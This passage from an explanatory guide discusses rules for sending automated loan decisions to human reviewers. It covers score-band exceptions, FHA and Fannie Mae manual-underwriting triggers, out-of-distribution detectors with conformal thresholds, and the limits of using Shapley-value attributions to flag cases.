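| Condition | The current model has scored the application, and the lender has not yet decided it |
| Threshold | Predicted default probability from 6% to 10% inclusive, before rounding |
| Owner | Head of credit risk, who alone may approve a change |
| Reviewer role | A trained loan reviewer who had no part in selling the loan and may approve or decline it |
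| Evidence shown | Application form with all edits, credit file, three months of bank statements, anything the applicant has sent; then the score and the 8% cut-off |
| Time limit | Two working days |
| Default action | No approval and no decline; the case moves to the head of credit risk |

"Before rounding" settles whether an applicant at 10.04% gets a review (she does not). Without it, two programmers could implement the same rule differently.

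The evidence row specifies an order because the display can influence the decision. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how judges' bail decisions changed when recommendations were added to the same risk predictions. Under version 3, the reviewer notes a provisional view before seeing which decision the score supports. The lender could instead show the recommendation and urge reviewers to question it. In a field experiment described in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. Neither finding shows that noting a provisional view helps, so the lender would have to test it.

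The default action matters most when the queue is long. Three reviewers together clear 60 cases a day, so they can meet the two-day limit only while no more than 120 are waiting. If the system approved cases when time ran out, the lender would make loans without review whenever the queue was too long, and a fraudster could exploit this by flooding the queue. If it declined them, software alone would be refusing applicants, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts for the lender's EU customers. Holding cases until someone reviews them avoids both problems, but the lender can't hold them indefinitely, because US law generally gives it 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision.

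As with the rule on account closures, software has to enforce this one. The payment system must not release money for any selected application without a recorded approval. Otherwise the lender has only what Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls an advisory review, where work can proceed even after a reviewer records a rejection.

### When two rules fire

Suppose the lender also has an income-check rule that requires a reviewer to confirm any stated monthly income above $25,000 before anyone decides the application. An applicant who states an income of $30,000 a month and scores 6.5% falls under both rules, which require different things.

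The lender needs a written order of precedence set in advance. A sensible order puts legal requirements first, data checks second, and judgments about the applicant last. Here the income check comes first. The reviewer finds that $30,000 is the applicant's annual income, corrects the field to $2,500, and reruns the model. Lowering the recorded income by $27,500 raises the log-odds by 1.375, from about −2.67 to −1.29, and the predicted probability rises to about 22%. The application now falls outside the score band. If the score-band review had come first, someone could have spent 24 minutes considering a 6.5% probability calculated from the wrong income.

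Precedence determines the order of work, but the log should list every rule that fired and the score at the time. If the log recorded only the income check, the lender would undercount the cases the score band selects. When two rules set different time limits or defaults, the lender can apply the shorter limit and the more cautious default, so a second rule never weakens the first.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

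The people who write review rules can't anticipate every case. A reviewer might notice that four unrelated applicants in her queue gave the same telephone number for their employers, and then find a fifth whom the system is about to approve at 3%. If no rule covers him and she has no way to refer him, the lender loses the benefit of her noticing the pattern, which is something people are good at.

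The lender can add a rule called "other" that lets any employee refer any undecided application for review. The employee must write down the reason first, and a different person must decide the case. The log marks these applications separately because employees chose them on suspicion, so their error rate is a poor guide to the rate for applications in general. The lender can also check which groups of applicants the referrals come from, since employees could use the rule to show favoritism.

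The "other" rule should account for only a small share of reviews. If it accounts for 30 of the month's 1,200, it is probably working as intended, but at 400, reviewers are choosing their own work again, perhaps because the written rules are bad. When the same reason recurs, such as a shared employer number, the owner can make it a separate rule.

### Exception rules in American mortgages

American mortgage lending has used rules like these on a large scale for years. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against losses on home loans. Lenders run applications through automated underwriting software that uses an FHA scoring tool called the TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, which returns "Accept" or "Refer". A Refer goes to a human underwriter. HUD's *Single Family Housing Policy Handbook 4000.1* also requires the lender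 to downgrade some Accepts to manual underwriting, including those where:

- the borrower has $1,000 or more in disputed accounts with a record of late or missed payment;
- a court discharged the borrower's bankruptcy within the past two years;
- the borrower lost a home through foreclosure, or through a short sale or similar arrangement, within the past three years;
- the borrower's business income has fallen by more than 20% over the period under analysis;
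- the file contains information that the scorecard cannot evaluate, or other information that affects whether the FHA can insure the loan.

HUD amends the handbook often, so a lender should check these figures against the current text. Most of the conditions are as specific as the invented lender's score band, but they don't depend on the score. If the tiler were applying for an FHA mortgage and her illness had cut her business income by a quarter, a person would have to underwrite the loan however good her score was. The last condition is open-ended, somewhat like the "other" rule, but it requires an underwriter who finds relevant information outside the score to act on it.

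The handbook takes away most of the lender's discretion over which applications get manual review but leaves the underwriter some discretion over whether to approve them. Manual underwriting has its own limits on debt relative to income, and the underwriter can exceed the basic limits only for borrowers with listed strengths, such as cash reserves.

Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, has software called Desktop Underwriter that returns "Out of Scope" when it cannot underwrite the product, mortgage or borrower described in the application. This result doesn't depend on a statistical test of whether the borrower resembles past ones, and it is separate from "Refer with Caution", which means that the loan appears too risky. The lender may still underwrite an Out of Scope loan manually if Fannie Mae's guidelines otherwise allow it. A lender that treated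 the result as a decline would turn away borrowers whose risk the software had not assessed.

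## How can a system recognise a case unlike its training data?

Fannie Mae's "Out of Scope" result covers loans that its software cannot underwrite. A lender also receives applications for ordinary loans that are unlike anything in its model's training data, and nobody can list all such cases in advance. To find them, the lender can use a detector, a program that scores how unusual each application is. Most detectors use only the inputs, so the score does not measure whether the applicant will repay.

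### Errors, rare cases and shifts

The applicant who stated an income of $48,000 a month had made a typing error, but a surgeon might earn that much. The stated figure would be the same in both cases, so someone has to check a payslip to tell which it is.

Other changes affect many applications at once. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but their relation to outcomes stays the same. In concept shift, that relation changes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes concept shift as common in tabular data (data in rows and columns), because tables often lack variables that affect the outcome.

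| Situation | Example | What an input-based detector can find |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid input | Annual income in the monthly field | The error, if the wrong value is itself unusual |
| Rare but valid case | A surgeon who earns $48,000 a month | The case, though it looks the same as an error |
| Shift in the population | New advertising brings in many students | More unusual cases, if the students differ enough from earlier applicants |
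| Changed relation between inputs and outcomes | A large local employer announces that it will close | Nothing, because its workers' applications look as they did before |

The employer's closure is the most dangerous of the four for the lender, because the employer's workers may default far more often without triggering any detector. The lender would have to learn of the closure from the news or from missed payments.

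### Range and category checks

The simplest detector checks each field against its permitted values. The lender's income-check rule, which sends any stated monthly income above $25,000 to a reviewer, is a range check. A category check might stop an application with an employment code that never occurs in the training data. These checks need almost no computation, and the reviewer can see at once which field failed. But they miss errors that stay within the range. An applicant who earns $1,900 a month and enters her annual income of $22,800 instead would pass.

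Range checks are still needed alongside more advanced methods. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested models that predicted deaths in intensive care by multiplying one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models became more certain as the error grew, so their uncertainty was worse than chance at identifying the altered records. The researchers explain that neural networks divide the possible inputs into open-ended regions, and a record far beyond the training data can lie deep inside a region of high confidence. The lender's logistic regression has a similar weakness.

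*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared detectors on two hospital datasets by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen case unlike the training data as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 50%. On one dataset, a plain neural network's confidence, used as a detector, scored 40.5% when an input was multiplied by 10 and 14.2% when it was multiplied by 1,000. The best detector that examined the inputs directly scored 84.4% at a factor of 10. Recording annual income as monthly multiplies the figure by 12, so even a good general detector could miss some errors that a range check on income would catch.

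### Distance from the training data

Range checks examine one input at a time, so they can miss an application whose inputs are each ordinary but very unusual in combination. Suppose past applicants have an average monthly income of $4,000 (standard deviation $1,000) and an average rent of $1,200 (standard deviation $300). People with higher incomes tend to pay more rent, and the correlation between the two is 0.8.

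The Mahalanobis distance takes that correlation into account. For an application with inputs *x*, its square is

*D*²(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the list of averages and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. For two inputs, with *a* and *b* as their distances from average in standard deviations and *ρ* as their correlation, the formula becomes *D*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

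| Applicant | Monthly income | Monthly rent | *D*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,500 | $1,650 | 2.5 |
| B | $2,500 | $1,650 | 22.5 |
| C | $5,500 | $750 | 22.5 |

Every income and rent in the table is 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so all three applicants would pass a sensible range check. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, about 29% of applicants have a *D*² of at least 2.5, but only about 1 in 77,000 have one of at least 22.5. Applicants with B's income typically pay about $840 in rent, and she pays almost twice that.

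B and C are equally far from the average, but a credit officer would worry only about B. The formula does not account for which combinations lead to default.

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the training data form a single cloud around the average. If half the past borrowers were students earning about $1,000 a month and half were professionals earning about $7,000, an applicant earning $4,000 would look typical by this measure, despite being unlike anyone in the data. A nearest-neighbor detector handles this better because it measures the distance from the new application to, say, the tenth-closest training case, which would be large for this applicant. Density methods estimate how closely packed the training data are around a case. One of them, the local outlier factor, compares that density with the density around the case's neighbors.

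All these methods depend on which inputs the designer includes and how they are weighted. If 35 of 40 inputs have nothing to do with repayment, differences in those 35 can dominate the distance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a Mahalanobis detector for images improved by more than 10 AUROC points on average when it used only the most relevant dimensions. But the best dimensions for finding one kind of foreign image made the detector worse at finding others, so a designer could not choose them without knowing which kind would appear.

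### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task. The lender could train ten versions of its model, each on a different random sample of past loans, and flag any application for which their estimates differ widely. Where the training data are plentiful, the estimates should be similar. Estimates ranging from 7.1% to 7.7% would suggest a familiar case, while a range of 3% to 19% would suggest an unfamiliar one.

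This works only if the versions can differ in the relevant way. In the earlier example, a mistyped annual income lowered a man's predicted default probability from 9% to 1.1%. Suppose all ten versions would give him 9% on correct data, but each extra $1,000 of income lowers the log-odds by between 0.04 and 0.06, depending on the version. With the mistyped income, their predictions range from 0.7% to 1.7%, so they all approve him and appear to agree closely.

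In tests by Ulmer and colleagues, ordinary ensembles failed to detect corrupted inputs. An "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to reach different solutions, did comparatively well on these inputs but not consistently in other tests. Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that an ensemble's members converge as training data accumulate, so their disagreement shrinks even for cases unlike anything in the data. Disagreement measures how much the models could still learn from more data of the same kind, so it doesn't show whether an applicant is unfamiliar.

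### Turning a score into a rule

A distance of 22.5 is hard to use in a rule until the lender knows how often ordinary applications score that high. The estimate above assumed a normal distribution, which real incomes and rents rarely follow. A conformal p-value avoids that assumption by comparing the new application with a sample of real ones.

The lender first builds the detector from its training data. It then draws 999 other applications at random from a recent ordinary period, as calibration cases, and computes their scores. For each new application, it counts how many calibration cases are at least as unusual:

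*p* = (number at least as unusual + 1) / (number of calibration cases + 1).

If 3 of the 999 are at least as unusual, *p* = (3 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.004. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula for scores on which low values are unusual. An ordinary application would get a *p* this low about 0.4% of the time, but that is not the probability that this application is ordinary.

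The exception rule could then send every application with *p* of 0.03 or less to a reviewer. When nothing has changed, it selects about 3% of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications, or 300, a quarter of the 1,200 its reviewers can handle. If it selects 900 one month, the population has probably shifted. Reviewers could check all 900 without finding out why, so the lender should also have the model's owner look for a common cause, such as a new advertising campaign or a changed form.

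The 3% depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new application were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this assumption. A lender would violate it by calibrating only on approved loans, because applicants with poor credit files would then look unusual even if the same kinds of people applied every month. Calibrating on the detector's own training cases would also violate it, because the detector tends to score those cases as less unusual than new ones.

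Even when the assumption holds, the 3% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the lender's one set might contain few or many unusual cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the true rate for a given set follows a beta distribution. With 999 cases and a threshold of 0.03, 95% of calibration sets would lead to roughly 200 to 420 selected applications a month. A lender whose set produces 380 should expect about 380 every month, so its own earlier months are a better baseline than the theoretical 300, though a count of 900 is far above both.

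Reusing one calibration set also makes the p-values depend on each other. Bates and colleagues show that this invalidates Fisher's combination test, a standard way to combine many p-values into one. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 20%. At the lender's ratio of ten to one, their formula gives a rate of 31%.

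Most of the applications the rule flags will be ordinary. If 20 applications unlike the training data arrive in a month and the rule catches them all, it will also flag about 300 ordinary ones. Only about 6% of the flagged applications will then be unlike the training data, and a reviewer who has cleared fifteen in a row may not look carefully at the next.

### How detectors perform in tests

Detectors work well when unfamiliar cases differ greatly from the training data. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on one hospital dataset and tested on patients from another, several detectors scored above 95%. Detectors did much worse with groups from within the same dataset. When patients over 70 were treated as familiar and younger ones as unfamiliar, no detector exceeded 57%. For a split by ethnicity, the best score was 61%. These patients may overlap so much with the familiar ones that no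 method could separate them, but a lender expanding to a new age group would face the same difficulty.

In the older study, Ulmer and colleagues left emergency patients out of the training data. The models could barely recognise these patients as new, even though they were clearly worse at predicting death in this group. Their AUROC was 0.71 to 0.74, against about 0.85 for most models on patients in general.

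Li and colleagues argue that better versions of these methods won't solve the problem. A model trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If an airplane happens to share the features the model associates with cats, the model may confidently classify it as a cat. A model can also be uncertain about an ordinary picture that contains both animals. Estimating how common a case is in the training data isn't enough either, because whether the case came from another source also depends on how common it would be in that source. For example, an income of $48,000 a month is rare among past borrowers, but it may be just as rare among fraudsters.

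Their argument applies less strongly to lending. They tested mainly images, and their hardest examples involve objects of an entirely new class, whereas a loan applicant still either repays or defaults. A detector that measures distance on the original inputs also doesn't depend on features the model learned for another purpose. And a lender needs to know only whether a person should look at an application, not where it came from. An application's being unusual can be a reasonable ground for review.

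Evidence on tabular data is still limited, but larger benchmarks are appearing. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that most research on unfamiliar data has used images and text. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,446 datasets for outlier detection, compared with 57 in the previous standard collection.

The way a tester splits the data can also inflate a detector's scores. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied tables whose rows belong to entities, such as users or regions. A random split puts rows from the same entity in both the reference data and the test. When they instead took the ordinary test cases from new entities, the scores of all eight detectors they compared fell by 5 to 16 points, and the ranking changed. A lender choosing a detector for use in new regions should therefore test it on whole regions held out of the reference data.

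### Why unfamiliar cases are not always wrong

A model can predict an unfamiliar application correctly and a familiar one wrongly. The surgeon's income is outside the training data, but the model's prediction that he is a safe borrower is probably right. The model underestimates the risk of lending to the workers at the closing factory, even though their applications look just like those in the training data.

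Shifts in the data tend to reduce accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models pre-trained to make predictions from tables, using three datasets that included home-equity credit lines. All nine did worse on shifted data, but the drop ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift. A detector that only registers a shift can't distinguish a negligible drop from a serious one.

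*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested shift detectors on 14 datasets, counting a shift as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. On a credit-default dataset, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, yet the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors raised an alarm almost every time. They did the same on an income dataset where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues explain that accuracy changes only when cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, while a distance changes with any movement.

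Their own detector briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while remaining accurate on known cases. This tends to be easier when the batch is unfamiliar in a way that hurts the model's performance. The detector caught most harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms than the older methods, but on the credit data one version raised no alarm 76% of the time and the other always raised one. It also tests cases in batches of 128, so it could warn the lender about a bad month but couldn't choose individual applications for review.

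A lender can check its detector once it knows which loans defaulted. Suppose the detector gave 2,000 approved loans a *p* of 0.03 or less, and the model predicted that 80 of them would default. If 84 did, the detector found unusual borrowers whose risk the model already predicted well. If 160 did, it found borrowers whose risk the model underestimated, and their loans could be useful for retraining.

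### What the reviewer needs

A flag alone doesn't help the reviewer judge a case better than the model. "Distance 22.5" is almost useless to him, but from "rent is about twice what applicants with this income usually pay" he can see what to check. Applicant B's reviewer might ask for her lease and learn that she shares the apartment with two others and entered the total rent. If he corrects her rent from $1,650 to $550 and reruns the model, her *D*² falls to about 4.8, which is ordinary, and the new score is based on the rent she actually pays.

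If the unusual values turn out to be correct, the reviewer has a harder task, since he may have seen as few such borrowers as there are in the training data. Like the suppliers in Costello's experiment, he needs information that isn't available to the model. To assess a fisherman with four months of income a year, the reviewer would need several years of tax returns and a policy on seasonal earnings. Without them, he is likely to approve or reject the application on a guess.

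The lender can also predict a range of probabilities for the applicant instead of a single misleading one. *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence* (Chen, 2022) used a detector to divide credit applicants into confident and unconfident sets, then gave a range of predictions for those in the unconfident set. A range from 3% to 15% would at least warn the reviewer not to rely on the model's 7%.

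### The burden on small groups

A detector selects people who differ from past borrowers, so it will tend to select members of groups the lender has rarely lent to, such as recent immigrants with short credit files. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, 13 of 14 detectors scored ordinary cases from new entities as more unusual than ordinary cases from familiar ones.

The conformal threshold doesn't prevent this, because its 3% is an average over all applicants. Suppose a group makes up 200 of the 10,000 monthly applicants, and the rule selects 30 of them (15%) and 270 of the other 9,800 (2.8%). The total is the expected 300, but members of the group are more than five times as likely to have to wait for a reviewer and search for extra documents.

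The lender could calibrate separately for each group, so that the rule selects about 3% of each. This requires enough calibration cases from every group. US law also bars lenders from using characteristics such as race or national origin in credit decisions, so separate thresholds based on them could be a legal problem. Wu and colleagues suggest instead removing a whole group from the reference data, scoring its members as if they were new, and using those scores for calibration. The lender could do this with regions or employers, so that being new to the lender would have less effect on whether the rule selects a case.

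Review can also help the people it selects, if the model would have declined them for reasons that don't apply to them. To find out whether it does, the lender can compare the group's waiting times, requests for documents and changed decisions with everyone else's. If reviewers clear 29 of the group's 30 flagged applications each month without changing anything, the rule is mostly delaying people, and the lender should find out which input is causing the flags.

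## When should one dominant input send a case to a reviewer?

The detectors described so far measure how unusual an application is, but not how much its unusual parts affect the score. A lender can also send a case to a reviewer when its score depends mostly on one input. Depending on how the lender measures dominance, this rule may not catch the applicant who typed his annual income into the monthly field.

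### How attribution divides a score

Additive attribution compares the model's output for one applicant with its output at a reference point, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the inputs. The inputs' contributions add up exactly to that difference, a property called completeness.

In the lender's logistic regression, each input's contribution to the log-odds is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline value. If the baseline is an average applicant who earns $4,000 a month, and each extra $1,000 lowers the log-odds by 0.05, a recorded income of $48,000 contributes −0.05 × 44 = −2.2.

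Attributing a score to individual inputs is harder when the inputs interact. Suppose a different model adds 0.4 to the log-odds for a recent late payment, 0.2 for a nearly full credit card, and another 0.6 if an applicant has both. An applicant with both is 1.2 above the baseline, but it isn't obvious how to divide the extra 0.6 between the two inputs. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average each input's effect across those orders.

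| Order | Effect of late payment | Effect of full card |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Full card first | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.7 | 0.5 |

For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

*φⱼ* = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers all *n*! orders, and *S* is the set of inputs that come before *j* in an order. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, so SHAP, a method for calculating these values, usually works from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) describes SHAP as widely adopted in credit risk, partly because US lenders must give reasons for declining applicants. A lender that already calculates contributions for that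 purpose could add a dominance rule with little extra work.

The baseline can change a contribution's sign. With the weight above, an income of $6,000 contributes −0.10 when the baseline is an average applicant earning $4,000, but +0.05 when it is an average approved borrower earning $7,000. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) suggests relating the baseline to the output value at which decisions change. The lender could use an applicant who scores exactly 8%, so that the contributions add up to a case's distance from the cut-off, but it would have to choose one of the many applicants with that score.

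### Why a dominant input may deserve a check

If one input largely determines a score, an error in that input can easily produce the wrong decision. A dishonest applicant or salesperson also has the most to gain from falsifying that input. It might be a proxy for a trait the lender is not allowed to use, as a ZIP code can be for race. Even if the input is accurate and lawful, a customer could reasonably object to a refusal based on one fact nobody has checked.

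One input can also dominate a score for good reason. A bankruptcy 30 months ago falls just outside the lender's two-year bar, and it may rightly outweigh a good income and a long tenancy. Once someone has confirmed the date in the court record, the bankruptcy's effect on the score is no reason for further review. The rule should therefore require the reviewer to verify the input first, and to reconsider the applicant only if the input is wrong or misleading.

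A dominance rule is poorly suited to finding proxies. Whether ZIP code acts as a proxy for race depends on how the two are related across all applicants, which can't be determined from how much each input contributed to one applicant's result.

### The share rule

The obvious measure of dominance is the largest absolute contribution divided by the sum of all the absolute contributions:

share = max |*φⱼ*| / Σ |*φⱼ*|.

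Suppose the lender sends every application with a share of at least 70% to a reviewer. Two invented applicants both start from a base log-odds of −3.0, a default probability of 4.7%.

| | Applicant D | Applicant E |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 1.8, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.09, −0.02, 0.01 |
| Share of the largest | 1.8 / 2.4 = 75% | 0.09 / 0.12 = 75% |
| Log-odds | −1.4 | −2.92 |
| Default probability | 19.8% | 5.1% |
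| Probability without the largest | 3.9% | 4.7% |

D's largest contribution determines whether the system automatically declines or approves the case, so it is worth checking. E is close to average in every respect, and the system approves her with or without her largest contribution. The share rule sends both to a reviewer because it measures only relative size. It also needs to require that the decision would change without the dominant input.

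The share rule can also miss the man with the mistyped income. His log-odds are −4.51. The base is −3.0 and income contributes −2.2, so his other contributions must add up to 0.69. If they are 0.50, 0.30 and −0.11, income has a 71% share and the rule sends his case to a reviewer. If they are 1.50 and −0.81, income has a 49% share and the system approves him without review, although the error has the same effect on his score.

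The largest share also depends on how the lender records its data. If D's largest input were three separate fields contributing 0.6 each, the largest share would fall from 75% to 25% with no change in the prediction. The scale matters too. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important input, and even the sign of a contribution, can differ depending on whether one explains the same model's log-odds, probability or accept-or-reject decision. A share rule therefore has to specify its scale, baseline and grouping of inputs, because changing any of them would select different people.

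### Would the decision change?

An input can have the largest Shapley value and still be unable to change the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three inputs, each either 0 or 1, and the score

*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃.

The system acts if the score is at least 1. When all three inputs are 1, the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The third input has the largest Shapley value, but setting it to 0 leaves a score of 2, so the system still acts.

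Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose looking for counterfactual explanations instead. They define one as a set of inputs whose replacement changes the decision, where replacing only some of them would not. The only such set here is *A*₁ and *A*₂ together. Replacing either one alone leaves the decision unchanged, so a test that changes one input at a time can miss a decision that rests on two mistaken inputs.

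Calculating Shapley values for the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0, only partly solves the problem. The values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly gives the third input no credit. But a system that acts only when both *A*₁ and *A*₂ are 1 has the same three values, and in that system changing either input alone would reverse the decision.

For the invented lender, a flip test can count any change in the automatic action as a flip. An approval flips if the new probability is 6% or more, because the application would then go to review or be declined automatically. A decline flips if the new probability is 10% or less.

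### Why subtracting a contribution is not a correction

The table for D and E subtracts the largest contribution, which in a logistic regression amounts to giving the applicant the baseline value for that input. The correct value usually differs from the baseline. Suppose D's 1.8 comes from late payments. The model adds 0.3 for each one above the average of one, and his credit file shows seven. A reviewer finds that two of them belong to another man with the same name. With five late payments, the contribution is 1.2 and the log-odds are −2.0, a default probability of 11.9%. The system still declines D at that probability, although it would approve him at the 3.9% calculated by subtracting the full 1.8.

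Interactions between inputs cause another discrepancy between subtracting an input's Shapley value and rerunning the model without that input. In the earlier example with the late payment and the full card, subtracting the late payment's 0.7 leaves 0.5, but rerunning the model without the late payment gives 0.2. The rerun removes all of the extra 0.6, which the model adds only when both inputs are present. Subtraction removes only half of it, because the Shapley calculation credits the other half to the card.

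A correction can also affect other inputs. If the lender corrects an applicant's income, it has to recalculate any ratio that uses income and check the 40% repayment cap again. The software should therefore rerun the whole application, including the policy rules.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues used loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer platform, to simulate how the explanation for a decision depends on the value used to replace an input. Their system used a logistic regression with 12 inputs and declined applicants with a default probability above 23%. One declined applicant wanted $28,000, about $16,000 more than average, and replacing that amount with the average reversed the decision. They then used regressions to estimate each input's value for similar approved applicants. The estimated loan amount was only $123 lower than his, so the amount no longer explained the decline. The only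 remaining explanation was his income, which was about $32,600 lower than the regression predicted.

Neither replacement is quite what a lender needs, because inputs that depend on each other have to change together. All the loans had the same interest rate and term, so the monthly installment, which was also an input, almost determined the loan amount. That probably explains much of why the regression came within $123. Using the average had the opposite problem. It changed the amount but not the installment, so it tested a loan of about $12,000 with the repayments of a $28,000 loan.

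### How reliable are the contributions?

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either one and predict about equally well, so retraining may shift credit from one to the other. For *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 models on breast cancer data. Two of the inputs, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, had a correlation of 0.98, and they swapped order in 48% of the comparisons between pairs of models.

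They also simulated a lender with five correlated income inputs and 25 versions of its model. For 43.2% of 6,602 declined applicants, the top reason for the decline depended on the version. A dominance rule might therefore send different people to review after each retraining, even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

That figure may not apply to a real lender. The simulation used a correlation of 0.7, but in another simulation in the same preprint, no top reasons changed at correlations from 0.5 to 0.7. Caraker and colleagues also tested 32,581 loans that they describe as Lending Club data and found no unstable pairs. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, so their order stayed the same. The order seems to become unstable only when inputs are closely correlated and similarly important. A lender can reduce this instability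 by adding the contributions of related inputs, such as salary, bonus and overtime, before calculating the share.

Stability may also depend on an input's importance. Lin and Wang trained 100 models on data from 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. Some inputs ranked consistently across the models, and an input's consistency was related to its importance. However, they ranked inputs by contributions added up over many accounts, and the dominant input for one applicant may be unimportant for most others.

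Two recent advances in stability do not make the largest contribution a reliable guide to whether the decision would change. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP gave more stable rankings than the alternatives it tested, including for decision trees and logistic regression. *RoSHAP* (2026) treats a contribution as varying with the data and the training run, and proposes a more robust measure of importance.

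The Shapley value also has several versions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that they can give very different results and that some assign credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Conditional Shapley values, which estimate missing inputs from the known ones, can do this. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that they divide credit between correlated inputs, so an input with zero weight can get as much credit as the one the model relies on. A reviewer could then waste time verifying an input that the model didn't use.

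*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic objection. It covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on its own function. The paper proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such a method cannot guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds when an input changes near its current value. For any contribution and any local behavior, there is a model that has both. Income can therefore have a large contribution in a model whose output stays the same when income changes modestly.

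This is a worst-case result, and trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP's performance was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, though simpler methods that examine only small changes to the input sometimes did much better on tabular data.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, so it doesn't cover the lender's logistic regression on the log-odds scale. But rerunning that model with a different income is just as easy as calculating income's contribution. With a more complicated model, the contributions may be misleading, but a rerun still shows exactly what the model would do with the new value.

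Contributions are also a weak safeguard against a dishonest developer. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can build a discriminatory model whose explanations hide its reliance on race or gender. A lender that buys its model shouldn't treat contributions that show no reliance on a protected trait as proof that the model ignores it.

### Testing plausible corrections

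The lender can skip attribution and test for specific mistakes. It lists the errors people commonly make, and the software reruns each application as if each error had occurred. An invented list might begin like this:

| Input | Correction to test | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stated monthly income | Divide by 12, if the result is at least $1,000 | Annual income in the monthly field |
| Existing repayments | Use the total from the credit file | The applicant left out a debt |
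| Late payments | Remove any recorded at an address the applicant hasn't given | The file includes another person's debts |

The exception rule could read: "A reviewer must verify an unverified input before the system acts if replacing that input alone with a listed value, and recalculating everything that depends on it, would change the automatic action." Limiting the rule to unverified inputs prevents repeated reviews of a fact that someone has already confirmed, such as the date of a bankruptcy.

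This rule sends the case of the man with the mistyped income to a reviewer whatever his other contributions are, because dividing $48,000 by 12 returns his probability to 9%. It can also catch errors that a range check misses, such as the annual income of $22,800 that passed as a monthly figure. If that application scored 3%, correcting the income to $1,900 a month would raise the log-odds by 1.045 and the probability to 8.1%, which is in the review band.

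The rule also doesn't flag unusual values that make no difference to the decision. A surgeon who really earns $48,000 a month and scores 0.3% would still score only 2.6% if his income were $4,000. The lender's separate income-check rule would stop his application anyway, but the lender might replace that rule with this one.

The test can find only the mistakes on its list, and a longer list selects more applicants whose information is correct. For example, the lender could reduce every stated income by 10% to look for exaggeration, but that would mostly select people just below the 6% threshold, whether or not they had exaggerated. Changing one input at a time also misses pairs of errors, as in the three-input example. The lender could test pairs, but with 20 possible corrections that would add 190 reruns per application and probably many false alarms.

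### Evidence from use

A search found no deployed uses of a rule that sends a case to a reviewer when one input dominates, and no study of whether such a rule catches more errors or leads to better decisions. Firms may use these rules without publishing the results. The closest research is *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), which proposes withholding a prediction when its explanation is of low quality. That condition is different because an explanation dominated by one input can still be of high quality.

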